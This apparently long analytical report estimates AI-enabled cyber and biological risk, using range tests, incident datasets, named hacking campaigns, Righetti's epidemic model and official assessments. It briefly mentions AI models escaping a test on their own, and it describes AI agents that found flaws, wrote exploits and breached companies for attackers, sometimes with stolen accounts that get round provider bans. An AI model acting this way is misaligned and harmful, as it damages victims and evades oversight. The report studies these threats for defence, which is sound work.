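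The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. According to its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 39% of "Hard" challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

### What the tests leave out

A range measures one part of P, the chance that an attack succeeds, for someone who has already picked a target and started a capable model. Active defenders could lower that chance a lot. Suppose a security team stopped nine out of ten attacks on a network where GPT-6.2 Astra would otherwise always succeed. At $168 an attempt for model use, each success would cost an average of $1,680, so an attack would still be worth trying against any victim worth more than that to the attacker. That figure leaves out the attacker's time and the risk of arrest. It also assumes that the attacker can use the model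 without safeguards, which OpenAI's public service does not allow.

The ranges also provide little evidence of how well models avoid detection. The Last Ones has no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that tries everything and sets off many can score as well as one that stays undetected. Irregular's shorter tests include evasion, and GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 at least once. But that total also covers network attacks and finding flaws, so it does not show how well or how reliably the model can evade detection.

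The testers also choose the target, whereas a real attacker has to find a worthwhile victim and turn access into money or damage, which makes real attacks harder than the test. But real attackers can look for an easy victim, as the person behind the firewall campaign did. Zero Energy's designers followed many standard security practices, so a model that fails on it may still be dangerous to organisations with weak security.

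The tests also don't measure a user's patience. AISI's staff know how to set up a model and will run it ten times if necessary. A user has little to do during a 15-hour attack if the model finishes it alone. But if the model stalls partway through, as GLM-5.2 did, the user has to decide whether to help it, start again or give up. Tests on a range can't show how many beginners would keep going, so they are of little use for estimating N, the number of attempts.

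Some of these limits mean that models may be more capable than the tests show. AISI describes the Zero Energy result as "a floor, not a ceiling", because a model may be able to do more than a particular test demands. In the July study, AISI did not try to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. AISI also warns against applying the hacking results to other abilities. The novice trials found that in biology, a good answer on a screen may not lead to success in a laboratory.

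### From release to use

If the lag stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model that can do what GPT-6.2 Astra did on Zero Energy would be published between about March and June 2027. But attackers could have the ability earlier, or start using it much later.

They could get it earlier because closed models are on sale too. The attacker in the firewall campaign used commercial AI services, so did not need to wait for open weights. Safeguards can block some of these users, but a developer will not recognise every harmful request, particularly when defenders ask for the same kind of help. Attackers who stole a model's weights would avoid both the wait and the safeguards.

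Attackers could also take longer to start using new models than the release dates suggest. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. It offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service in October and published the weights in November, which adds about a month to the four-month lag behind Mythos 5. An attacker who wants to avoid monitoring then has to buy or rent powerful computers, get the model running and connect it to other software. Criminals whose existing methods still make money may not bother.

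Defenders' time to prepare begins when they can use the closed model to find and fix their own weaknesses, which may be before or after its public release. It can end without a new model release, because people can adapt published weights to particular tasks and build better tools around them. An open-weight model that fails a range at release might therefore pass it a few months later.

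## What has been observed of real attackers

Tests on simulated networks show what a model can do for someone who has already chosen a target, and reports of real attacks show who has used that help and what came of it. Most of the public record is about hacking, because a break-in leaves traces on the victim's machines and often in an AI company's logs. Accidents such as the Hugging Face break-in, in which models escaped from a test on their own, are a separate matter because no attacker intended them.

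### Counting reports

*AI Hacking Incidents*, a public dataset, lists 289 cyberattacks from January 2023 to 17 November 2026 in which attackers used AI or credible sources suspect that they did. In 197 of them, AI only assisted a human. In the other 92, it did attack work itself, with some human direction in 67 cases and on its own in 25.

| Year | Reported attacks | AI did attack work itself |
|---|---|---|
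| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 (16%) |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 (45%) |

All five reports from 2023 are about faked voices or faces, including a cloned voice used in a fake kidnapping. The first cases in which AI did some of the hacking came in 2025.

Each entry in the dataset has one of three grades, based on confidence that the attackers used AI at all. In a "confirmed" case, the AI company, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that they did and has direct evidence, such as recovered instructions to a model. In a "strong" case, a credible security firm or agency infers AI use from traces, such as code that looks like a language model's work. A "suspected" case has thin or second-hand evidence, or only the attacker's word. The dataset has 146 confirmed cases, 110 strong and 33 suspected. Even in a confirmed case, AI may have made little difference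 or the attack may have failed.

*AI Hacking Incidents* warns that its numbers come from published reports, which "show what got noticed and written up". Each entry is one operation, so an attempt to imitate the voice of Ferrari's chief executive counts the same as a campaign against hundreds of companies would. Most entries also depend on a single investigation, since 201 of the 289 have only one independent publisher and another 31 come only from an incident database.

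The rise from 80 reports to 177 doesn't show that attacks doubled, because security firms now have more reason to look for AI and to mention it when they find it. The growing share of cases in which AI did attack work is better evidence of a real change, since a general increase in reporting would also add cases in which it didn't. But reporting biases this share too, because a firm is more likely to publish an attack that an AI system ran than one in which the attacker used a chatbot to correct an email.

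People can also blame AI for too much. In mid-November 2026, within a few days of an FBI warning about an AI hacking tool called ARTEX, outages affected Microsoft 365, flights across the United States and several large American banks. Stanton (2026) reports in *What is ARTEX?* that technical problems explained several of the outages, and that no evidence had emerged linking any of them to the tool.

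### What unskilled attackers ask for

AI has made the number of techniques an attacker uses a poor guide to their skill. Security teams have traditionally judged attackers partly by this number, because someone who could write malicious software, steal passwords and hide from security programs probably had years of training or a team.

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They compared each account's use of Claude with MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

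Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the attacker posed, how much the model contributed and the actual or possible impact. Skill had a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the score, so differences in skill would account for only about 8% of the variation in it.

The stage at which people used AI in an attack was a better indicator of their risk. About two-thirds of the accounts used Claude to write malicious software, which an attacker can do before touching a victim's network. Only 54 of the 832 used it to move between machines inside a network they had already entered. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

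The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of this rise. Their score also adds its parts together, whereas the product N × P × h multiplies them, so someone who builds a working attack tool but has no known victim can still get a high score. That makes sense for a company deciding which accounts to investigate, but a rise in the score does not measure how much more damage attackers did.

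The 832 accounts are also not a random sample of attackers, because Anthropic had to detect them and Guru and colleagues then chose those with enough detail to classify. Their study describes what people tried to get from one company's models, and an unskilled person can ask for as many techniques as an expert can.

### The attacker who breached 14 companies

Asking an AI agent can be enough to break into a company. In early 2026, the owner of a server discovered that an intruder was using it to attack other organisations, copied the intruder's files, and gave them to security researchers at OALABS. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes more than 1,000 recorded sessions with AI agents, mostly Anthropic's Claude Code, and the breach of at least 14 companies.

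The attacker often gave only vague instructions. Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, checked that the code had worked and collected data. OALABS concluded that the agent supplied much of the structure and technical skill that the attacker seemed to lack. The models were already at least a generation old, and their responses across all the sessions included only ten policy objections.

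The attacker still made careless mistakes while using Claude. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), he asked Claude to help edit his CV, which contained his full name, location and education. He later revealed his home IP address while investigating a possible break-in on one of his own machines.

The logs also contain no sign that he made any money. Claude estimated what the stolen data was worth, and he eventually got a list of ways to profit from it, though the models objected most at this stage. He may have made money that the logs don't record. But a list of suggestions isn't enough to sell stolen data or collect a ransom, since both involve dealing with other people.

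The case also shows a weakness in relying on AI companies to monitor their users. The attacker had stolen his copy of Claude from a software developer who was using it to design websites, and he had other people's copies stored away. A company that bans such an account may be banning the victim of the theft, while the thief switches to another stolen copy.

### Where prior skill still counts

Talos, the threat research group of the network company Cisco, argued in August 2026 that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what they can achieve with AI. Its researchers collected logs and files that attackers left behind while using several companies' models.

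One attacker with little understanding of programming had an AI model build a tool to knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic. The attacker seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions that could send the traffic. But the attacker needed the model to fix every fault, and it became less and less likely to help.

In another case, the AI built and ran a system meant to email tens of millions of addresses for someone who knew the bulk-email business well but was not a software developer. Some of the addresses probably belonged to people who had never signed up. The messages failed a standard authenticity check throughout the recorded period, and Gmail eventually began limiting them. The AI spent a substantial share of the sessions fixing problems its own earlier changes had caused.

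A third attacker was better at running break-ins than at programming. Their AI-written tools mislabelled some weaknesses and had features that did not work, but still gathered a lot, including 3,048 files in one folder. The most skilled users in Talos's collection used AI to find series of previously unknown software flaws that they could report or sell.

These findings fit with Anthropic's better than they first appear to. Guru and colleagues counted the techniques people used AI for, while Talos looked at how well the results worked. An unskilled attacker can attempt almost as many techniques as an expert but do most of them badly. The person behind the firewall campaign fits this description too.

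The cases suggest that AI has reduced the skill needed to break in more than the skill needed to profit from a break-in or avoid identification. That inference comes from a handful of attackers, most of whom used models that newer ones have since surpassed. A stronger agent that fixed its own mistakes would remove much of the difficulty faced by the novices Talos described, though it might not help them sell what they stole.

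AI agents can also do worse than the person using them. In July 2026, the OECD's AI incident monitor, which uses AI-written summaries, recorded a case in which a hacker set an AI system to attack targets on its own. Those attacks failed because they could not get past login checks, but the hacker's manual attacks succeeded, according to the OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026).

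### A hundred break-ins for $5,000

By October 2026, some criminals were leaving nearly all the work to AI agents. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a Chinese-speaking hacker whose agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites in about three weeks and succeeded at more than 100 companies. The hacker's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long, and a successful break-in typically took the agents about 23 hours.

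Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge, who discovered the campaign, estimated that it used about $5,000 worth of AI services, or about $50 per successful break-in. About one attempt in 12 succeeded, so each attempt cost roughly $4. At that price, even victims with little to steal can be worth attacking, as in the invented example of falling costs. However, the $5,000 leaves out the hacker's time and the risk of arrest.

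The short instructions don't prove that this hacker was unskilled, because an expert might also leave routine work to agents. Not every break-in reached anything valuable, either. The farm equipment maker Deere said it had no indication that the hacker had reached sensitive information. The home appliance maker SharkNinja said the affected site held only product support information. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took overall.

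Fagerland was nevertheless impressed by some of the agents' work. In one case they found no weakness in a large company's main public application, so they searched for related systems. After hours of trial and error, they reported finding a way in through one of them. He said this was "not script kiddie stuff", referring to amateurs who run other people's tools.

An earlier campaign had far fewer targets. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that used Claude to attempt break-ins at about 30 organisations and succeeded at a small number. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The targets included government agencies and large technology companies, which are usually much harder to break into than an online shop, so we can't measure how much AI agents improved in the year between the two campaigns by comparing them. But both a state and an ordinary criminal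 had used agents to carry out attacks, as well as chatbots for advice.

The state group also shows how little we can learn about a skilled attacker by counting techniques. It used 30, fewer than some of the low-risk accounts in Anthropic's study. Guru and colleagues still gave it the maximum risk score of 100, because it had set Claude up to link the stages of an attack and make many of the decisions.

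AI has also helped criminals carry out a kind of attack that was new to them. In May 2026, Google reported stopping a criminal group that had used AI to find a previously unknown flaw in a widely used administration program and write code to exploit it. The group had planned to use the flaw against many victims at once. OECD's *Google Thwarts First AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit Attempt* (2026) calls it the first known case of its kind. Such an attack is more worrying than one on weak passwords, because nobody can install a patch for a flaw that the software's makers don't know about.

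### A record of careless attackers

Several of the best-documented campaigns were discovered because the attackers made mistakes. The intruder in the 14-company case kept his files on someone else's server. Fagerland found the Chinese-speaking hacker while searching the internet for installations of an AI tool that users had left exposed. iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op* reports that an exposed server also revealed an operation that used Claude Code to help steal passwords and other login details, with more than 900 compromises. The attacker in the firewall campaign made a similar mistake.

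Skilled attackers are probably less likely to make such mistakes. The public record may therefore make AI-assisted attackers look less skilled than they are as a group and exaggerate how much of AI's effect comes from lowering the skill an attack requires. An intelligence agency that runs an open-weight model on its own computers leaves no logs with an AI company and perhaps no obvious sign of AI on the victim's network.

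AI companies' own reports can cover attackers who never leave a server exposed, but each company can report only the attackers it catches using its own models. An attacker who switches to an open-weight model and continues attacking no longer appears in these reports.

### What officials saw in autumn 2026

Government agencies hear from many victims who never speak publicly, so their accounts can correct for some of these biases. In September 2026, they had not yet seen the wave of attacks that many people expected. In June, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had warned that the most advanced AI could transform cyber operations within months. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that as of 22 September software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had yet observed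 a comparable rise in attacks.

That changed within two months. On 24 November, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a post by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributed the rise to attackers using AI-agent software designed for authorised security testing. Cheap open models and illegal resale of access to closed ones helped keep the cost down.

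Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the NCSC's judgement that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". These agents were faster, cheaper and more thorough than people, and learned instantly from failure. They were also noisy, which made them easy to detect, although the agency warned that future tools might be quieter. It said that standard security practices could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

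This is encouraging mainly for organisations that already follow those practices. An old weakness in an obscure system might once have gone unexploited for years because no attacker had time to look for it, but an agent can now find it in minutes. Similarly, a noisy attack is easier to catch only if someone is monitoring for it, and a small firm without a security team might not notice until the attacker had left.

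On 13 November the FBI warned that ARTEX was letting people with "minimal technical expertise" carry out complex operations against several targets at once (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*). In some break-ins, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining high-level access in under three hours. The NCSC named ARTEX as the tool getting most attention at the time, but said such tools gave typical attackers no new capability.

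The FBI's and NCSC's descriptions can both be true. The FBI was describing attacks that took less skill and had wider reach, while the NCSC was describing attacks that were not much more advanced than before, because they still used weaknesses that capable hackers already knew how to exploit. Neither agency gave the number of attacks before and after the change, so the size of the increase is unknown.

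ARTEX also shows how quickly attack software can get out of its maker's control. Its developer published it in August 2026, said in October that criminals had abused it, and then took it down. Copies and modified versions kept circulating, along with a paid version. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 control panels for the tool exposed on the internet. Some of these may belong to legitimate security testers, and the count would miss any panels on private networks.

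On 5 December the FBI called ARTEX one example of a broader shift towards largely automated attacks. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) reports that such campaigns had been hitting government, law enforcement and other important sectors since at least October. Despite the term "Super Intelligence" in the title, the main signs of an AI agent it lists are fast decisions and quick changes after a failure. These make an attacker more productive, but they don't make the agent better than the best human hackers.

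### What the attacks cost their victims

The published cases mostly give numbers of victims or stolen records and say little about money lost.

*FBI warning* (2026), the Salina Post's reprint of an FBI alert, links ARTEX to attacks on South Korean financial institutions that exposed personal information about roughly 67,000 people. It also describes a breach affecting customers of a backup service, which led to attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 other organisations. Some of those attempts may have failed, so the 2,250 figure is not a count of victims.

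On 22 October 2026, the European Commission detected an attack that reportedly also involved ARTEX. The attack disrupted payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation for more than ten days, according to *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026). Some of the disruption occurred because the Commission took several services offline as a precaution. Investigators found no evidence of a data breach affecting staff broadly and knew of no ransom demand.

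Payment card theft is easier to connect to a profit. Claims Journal reports that in September 2026 the security firm Gambit described a series of break-ins by AI agents at 25 companies, in which the attackers stole at least 600,000 credit card records.

| Campaign | Reported reach | Known consequences |
|---|---|---|
| 14-company case | At least 14 companies | Stolen data, with no sign of profit in the logs |
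| Card thefts described by Gambit | 25 companies | At least 600,000 card records stolen |
| Chinese-speaking hacker | More than 100 companies | Unclear how much data the hacker took |
| Theft of login details | More than 900 successful compromises | Login details stolen |
| South Korean financial institutions | Several institutions | Personal information on about 67,000 people stolen |
| European Commission | One organisation | Staff services disrupted for more than ten days |

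These campaigns did real harm, but none is known to have caused damage on the scale of NotPetya, which was carried out without modern AI. The campaign that compromised the most targets also isn't necessarily the most harmful, since stealing 600,000 card records from 25 companies could easily hurt more people than breaking into 100 websites that hold little of value.

### Is harm growing more slowly than ability?

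In just over a year, AI systems went from assisting hackers to completing attacks on difficult test networks. If harm had grown as quickly, we should see clearer signs of it. Two pieces of evidence from 2026 are less reassuring than they seem.

Researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, but that the share of flaws attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. This suggests that the increase did not make the average flaw more likely to be used in an attack.

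However, if the share of flaws that attackers exploit stays constant while the total doubles, the number they exploit also doubles. At 1.4%, attackers would exploit 700 of 50,000 flaws and 1,400 of 100,000. The figures are therefore consistent with exploitation growing as fast as discovery. They also don't measure how many victims each flaw affects, since attackers might use one flaw against a dozen companies and another against a million computers. And attackers may not have had time to exploit flaws that researchers recorded in October or November.

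On 21 October 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which security researchers had found with the help of AI. Many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit the flaws before website owners could install the fixes. According to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026), attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers by 26 October, but nobody had reported mass exploitation.

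Five days is a short time to wait, given that WannaCry struck about two months after its patch came out. Attackers who got into websites through PHP might also have stayed quiet while they decided what to steal. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), organizations including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to their sites. This may have prevented attacks, but it also means the flaws disrupted services even without a mass attack.

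There are good reasons to expect harm to grow more slowly than ability. If AI speeds up break-ins but not the work of turning them into money, that work limits how much criminals can earn. Cheaper attacks also let criminals target more victims, but the new victims tend to have less to steal.

Some of the harm may also have already happened without anyone noticing, because spies and thieves of login details want to stay hidden, and months may pass before anyone uses what they stole. Companies also have reasons not to publicise their losses. Most of the victims listed in the Chinese-speaking hacker's records did not reply to Reuters.

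The official accounts also changed quickly. In September they reported no visible rise in attacks to match the growth in AI's ability, but by November they reported one. Harm may therefore have lagged behind ability in the summer of 2026 but not in the autumn. There is fairly strong evidence that the number of automated break-ins rose, but much weaker evidence for any claim about total losses, in either direction.

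### Why misuse in biology is harder to see

*AI Hacking Incidents* covers only cyberattacks, so it can't show how often people try to misuse AI in biology or chemistry. Such attempts would be much harder to count. A failed break-in can leave a record on the target's machines, but someone who asks a model about a pathogen and then gives up leaves no victim or damage. The developer of a closed model may have a record of the conversation, but has to tell it apart from questions asked by students and researchers. If the model runs on the person's own computer, nobody else may have a record.

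Aum Shinrikyo tried for years to make biological and chemical weapons with little interference from the police, so a lack of publicised attempts with AI would be weak evidence that nobody was trying. It would be better evidence that nobody had succeeded on a large scale, because a mass poisoning is hard to hide. However, investigators might struggle to tell a deliberate outbreak of disease from a natural one.

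## Expert estimates and official threat assessments

As far as anyone knows, no lone attacker has ever deliberately started an epidemic, so nobody can estimate the risk by counting past cases. To estimate how much AI changes that risk, researchers have to combine data, such as the number of trained biologists, with judgements about how many of them would try to start one. AI developers and governments make similar judgements when they decide which attackers to worry about, though they usually express them in words rather than numbers.

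### Righetti's six factors

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, estimated the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic. An epidemic here means an outbreak of a contagious disease that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. A "lone attacker" can be a group of up to five, provided that no state or terrorist organisation directs them. The estimate multiplies six factors:

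expected deaths a year = A × L × O × R × E × D

- A is the number of people with a given level of education and enough money for the equipment.
- L is the share of them who could make a known virus in a working laboratory.
- O is the share of those who could also overcome the practical obstacles outside the laboratory, such as getting materials and escaping notice.
- R is the share who would try in a given year.
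- E is the chance that a release becomes an epidemic.
- D is the number of deaths if it does.

This is a more detailed version of N × P × h. A and R give the number of attempts; L, O and E give the chance of success; and D is the harm.

Righetti then asked what would change if AI could coach people in both laboratory work and planning, which he defined by two test results. In a three-month randomised trial, the share of science graduates who made a virus from start to finish would have to be 10 percentage points higher with AI than without it. Attack plans that such graduates wrote with AI's help would also have to average 7 out of 9 from a panel of security experts. In RAND's earlier study, teams with only the internet averaged 3.5.

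The table shows the values from Righetti's summary. Where the baseline and AI-case figures differ, it gives both, with the baseline first. The last two rows are products of the printed values, calculated by hand.

| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (A) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus (L) | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Could overcome practical obstacles (O) | 67% | 33% | 33% |
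| Would try in a year, per million (R) | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Release becomes an epidemic (E) | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.12% → 0.24% | 0.04% → 0.87% | 0.01% → 0.26% |
| Share of the total | 70% → 18% | 23% → 63% | 8% → 19% |

Righetti's summary labels O as the share of people who would be caught or stopped, but his derivation shows that it is the share who are not. If the label were correct, science graduates would be the largest source of risk even without AI. His main text also uses 26% instead of 33% for the two larger groups, which changes the shares only slightly.

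The hand-calculated totals are about 0.17% a year in the baseline and 1.4% with AI. With the 26% figure, they are about 0.16% and 1.1%. Righetti's central estimates are 0.15% and about 1%. They differ from the hand-calculated totals because he ran 100,000 simulations that drew each factor from a range of possible values.

### Who drives the risk

In the baseline, biology PhDs account for about 70% of the risk, although there are only 150,000 of them. With AI coaching, their share falls to 18%, even though AI doubles their chance of success. Science graduates become the main source of risk, because there are 20 million of them and AI makes each one 11 times as likely to succeed. Sandberg and Nelson's chain-of-steps model predicts the same kind of shift.

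Nearly half of the increase depends on Righetti's assumption that science graduates and the "others" would be twice as likely to try if they knew that AI had greatly improved their chances. Without that doubling, the hand-calculated total for the AI case would be about 0.8% instead of 1.4%.

Righetti also assumes that a biology PhD is ten times as likely to try as a science graduate, whereas Amodei suspects that able people are less willing. Righetti reasons that biologists are more aware of the possibility and more likely to succeed, and notes that the main suspect in the 2001 anthrax attacks was an anthrax researcher. If PhDs were only as willing as science graduates, the baseline would fall from 0.17% to 0.06%, but the AI case only from 1.4% to 1.2%. AI would then multiply the risk by 18 instead of 8, but the added risk would hardly change, at 1.1 percentage points instead of 1.2.

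The AI case may also overstate what real attackers would gain. Righetti estimates that only about a third of would-be attackers who work for a month would still be working after three months, and 8% after a year. Yet he adds the full 10 percentage points from a three-month trial to the success rate of all science graduates, including those who would give up sooner. The few who kept going for a year, though, might gain more than 10 points. No published trial, including Active Site's, has shown an effect as large as the one Righetti describes.

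### Where the values come from

The evidence is much better for some factors than for others. Righetti estimated the number of people from American statistics on degrees and wealth, scaled up to the world. He estimated deaths from the record of natural epidemics, with a central value of 2.5 million.

The evidence for O is less direct. In one database of terrorist plots, 10 of 48 attempts by individuals to get a biological agent succeeded. Righetti also looked at 23 sophisticated heists, five of which failed. He treated their success rate as an upper limit because thieves with that much skill and money are unusual. He then raised his estimate because anyone who can make a virus is probably also better than average at solving practical problems.

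Willingness is the hardest factor to estimate. Righetti judged that about two science graduates in 30 years had pursued biological weapons in a way that suggested they might have tried to start an epidemic, a rate of 0.01 per million graduates a year. He also compared this with American attempts to assassinate a president, at about 0.1 per million people a year. He settled on 0.03 for science graduates, with a range from 0.003 to 0.3. Even if that range is right, the true rate could be ten times higher or lower than his estimate.

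Experts in an earlier survey had often given much higher rates. Righetti thought some had misread the question, so he gave their answers less weight than the historical comparisons. He also gave the survey little weight for E, because the answers clustered at two extremes on whether anyone could already identify a virus that would spread widely. His 20% comes largely from private conversations with experts, and he withheld some of his reasoning because it could help an attacker. That was sensible, but it means readers can't check the figure.

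### How uncertain the estimates are

Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed a draft and gave their own estimates. The table shows central estimates, with 90% ranges in brackets. Each of the reviewers' numbers is the median of their answers.

| | Baseline | AI coaches laboratory work and planning |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) |
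| Yearly chance, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Expected deaths a year, Righetti | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Expected deaths a year, reviewers | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

Expected deaths are an average over many possible years. Nearly all of those years would have no such epidemic, but in a few, one would kill hundreds of thousands or millions of people.

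The ranges for the baseline and the AI case overlap a great deal, but most of the uncertainty comes from factors that affect both, such as how many people would try. Someone who thinks very few people would try should lower both estimates. The overlap therefore doesn't mean that AI might make no difference.

Righetti's central figures are medians, which can mislead anyone weighing costs against benefits. His ranges extend much further above the median than below it, so the average is higher. If the simulated chances roughly follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve when plotted on a scale of powers of ten), the average is more than twice the median in both cases.

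Righetti also considered AI that could help people find a more dangerous virus. This raised the estimated yearly chance of an epidemic only to 1.3%, but it raised expected deaths to 52,000 a year because each epidemic would be worse. AI coaching, by contrast, lowers the skill needed to cause an epidemic.

### What a larger group of experts expected

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters. The resulting paper, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), reports that the median expert estimated a 0.3% yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI reached certain levels of ability, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3% at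 the lower rate and about 14% at the higher one.

The experts estimated that two measures together would bring the risk back close to the baseline, whether AI enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to make a known virus, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The first measure was to keep the strongest models closed and protect them against attempts to get round their safeguards. The second was for major economies to require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The first measure is hard to apply to models whose weights are already public.

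Most respondents expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did so in 2025. Taken literally, the survey therefore implies that the median expert's estimate should already have risen to 1.5%.

The experts may also have overestimated what the test result would mean, so that conclusion is premature. Active Site's novices had o3 and still did far worse than forecasters had predicted. Forecasters underestimated how soon AI would reach its test scores, but they also assumed too readily that it would help beginners in a laboratory. These errors push the estimated risk in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

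The survey's 1.5% and Righetti's 1% are estimates of different things, so their similarity does not mean that they support each other. The survey covers epidemics with any human cause and at least 100,000 deaths, while Righetti covers only lone attackers but also counts smaller epidemics. The estimates are also not independent. Righetti used the survey as evidence for several of his factors, the Forecasting Research Institute recommended his five forecasters because of their answers to it, and all 11 reviewers saw his reasoning before giving their own estimates.

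### The attackers in developers' policies

AI developers also have to decide whom they are worried about. Most leading developers have safety policies that work as if-then commitments. If tests show that a model has crossed a threshold of ability, the company must apply certain safeguards. Many thresholds in biology and chemistry refer to the kind of person the model might help.

Anthropic's lower threshold concerns people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, who want to make known weapons. A higher one concerns state weapons programmes with moderate resources. In February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help such programmes, as Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, points out. (This is a master's project at Tsinghua University, separate from the study of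 novices by Zhang, Knight and colleagues.)

Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level if it can meaningfully help novices create known biological or chemical threats, and the "Critical" level if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework refers instead to actors with low to medium resources. A skilled biologist with little money would count as low-resourced under Google DeepMind's framework but not as a novice under OpenAI's, so the two companies could test the same model and disagree about whether it had crossed a threshold.

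OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. This definition fits Righetti's 20 million science graduates better than his 200 million others, and the science graduates also account for most of the risk in his AI case. A trial with philosophy graduates is therefore weak evidence about whether a model has crossed OpenAI's threshold, though it may be good evidence of how far an ability has spread.

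OpenAI's 2025 thresholds for hacking describe what the model can do without specifying a type of user. This makes sense because the user's skill matters less in hacking than in laboratory work.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also treats cyberattacks and biological weapons differently. It describes criminals and state-linked groups that already use AI in cyberattacks. Its discussion of biological weapons focuses mainly on novices, because several developers added safeguards in 2025 after they could not rule out that their models would help novices.

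### Britain's assessment to 2028

The UK's NCSC expects AI to strengthen attackers who are already capable. In its November 2026 annual review, the agency says it is "highly likely" that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by 2028, according to The Next Web's *UK cyber agency warns of AI-powered ransomware on infrastructure by 2028* (2026). It makes the same judgement about China, Russia and other states routinely using AI in their cyber operations, and it considers China the state best placed to use AI against infrastructure.

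The NCSC ties such phrases to fixed ranges of probability, and "highly likely" means roughly 80–90%. That makes the forecast much easier to check than Righetti's. If no such ransomware attack has happened by the end of 2028, the NCSC will have been wrong about something it considered at least 80% likely. But a single attack would prove it right, so the forecast does not show how much damage to expect.

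The agency also expects attackers' goals and methods to stay broadly the same. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is unlikely to change attackers' basic goals but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports a forecast by the agency's chief, Richard Horne, that by 2028 attackers will probably use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale. In the year to August 2026, 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of real login details. Of the factors in the product, the NCSC mainly expects AI to increase the number of attacks and their chance of success.

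Most biological threat models, by contrast, focus on people who can't yet do any harm. In January 2024 the NCSC also emphasised that AI would help novice criminals and hackers-for-hire. The 2026 review still covers criminals but gives states a larger part. The agency forecasts and the biological models may both be right about their own fields. A state can gain a lot from AI that speeds up thousands of break-ins, while the largest change in Righetti's estimate comes from people who would otherwise fail.

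NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which looks ahead to 2028, draws on classified intelligence, public research and industry knowledge. The classified intelligence could be especially useful for estimating attackers' intentions, where Righetti had the least evidence. But outsiders can't examine it, so they have to judge the agency partly by how accurate its forecasts prove.

Even a two-year forecast can quickly need revision. About a month after the annual review, the NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that progress in the strongest models has changed the risk for all organisations.

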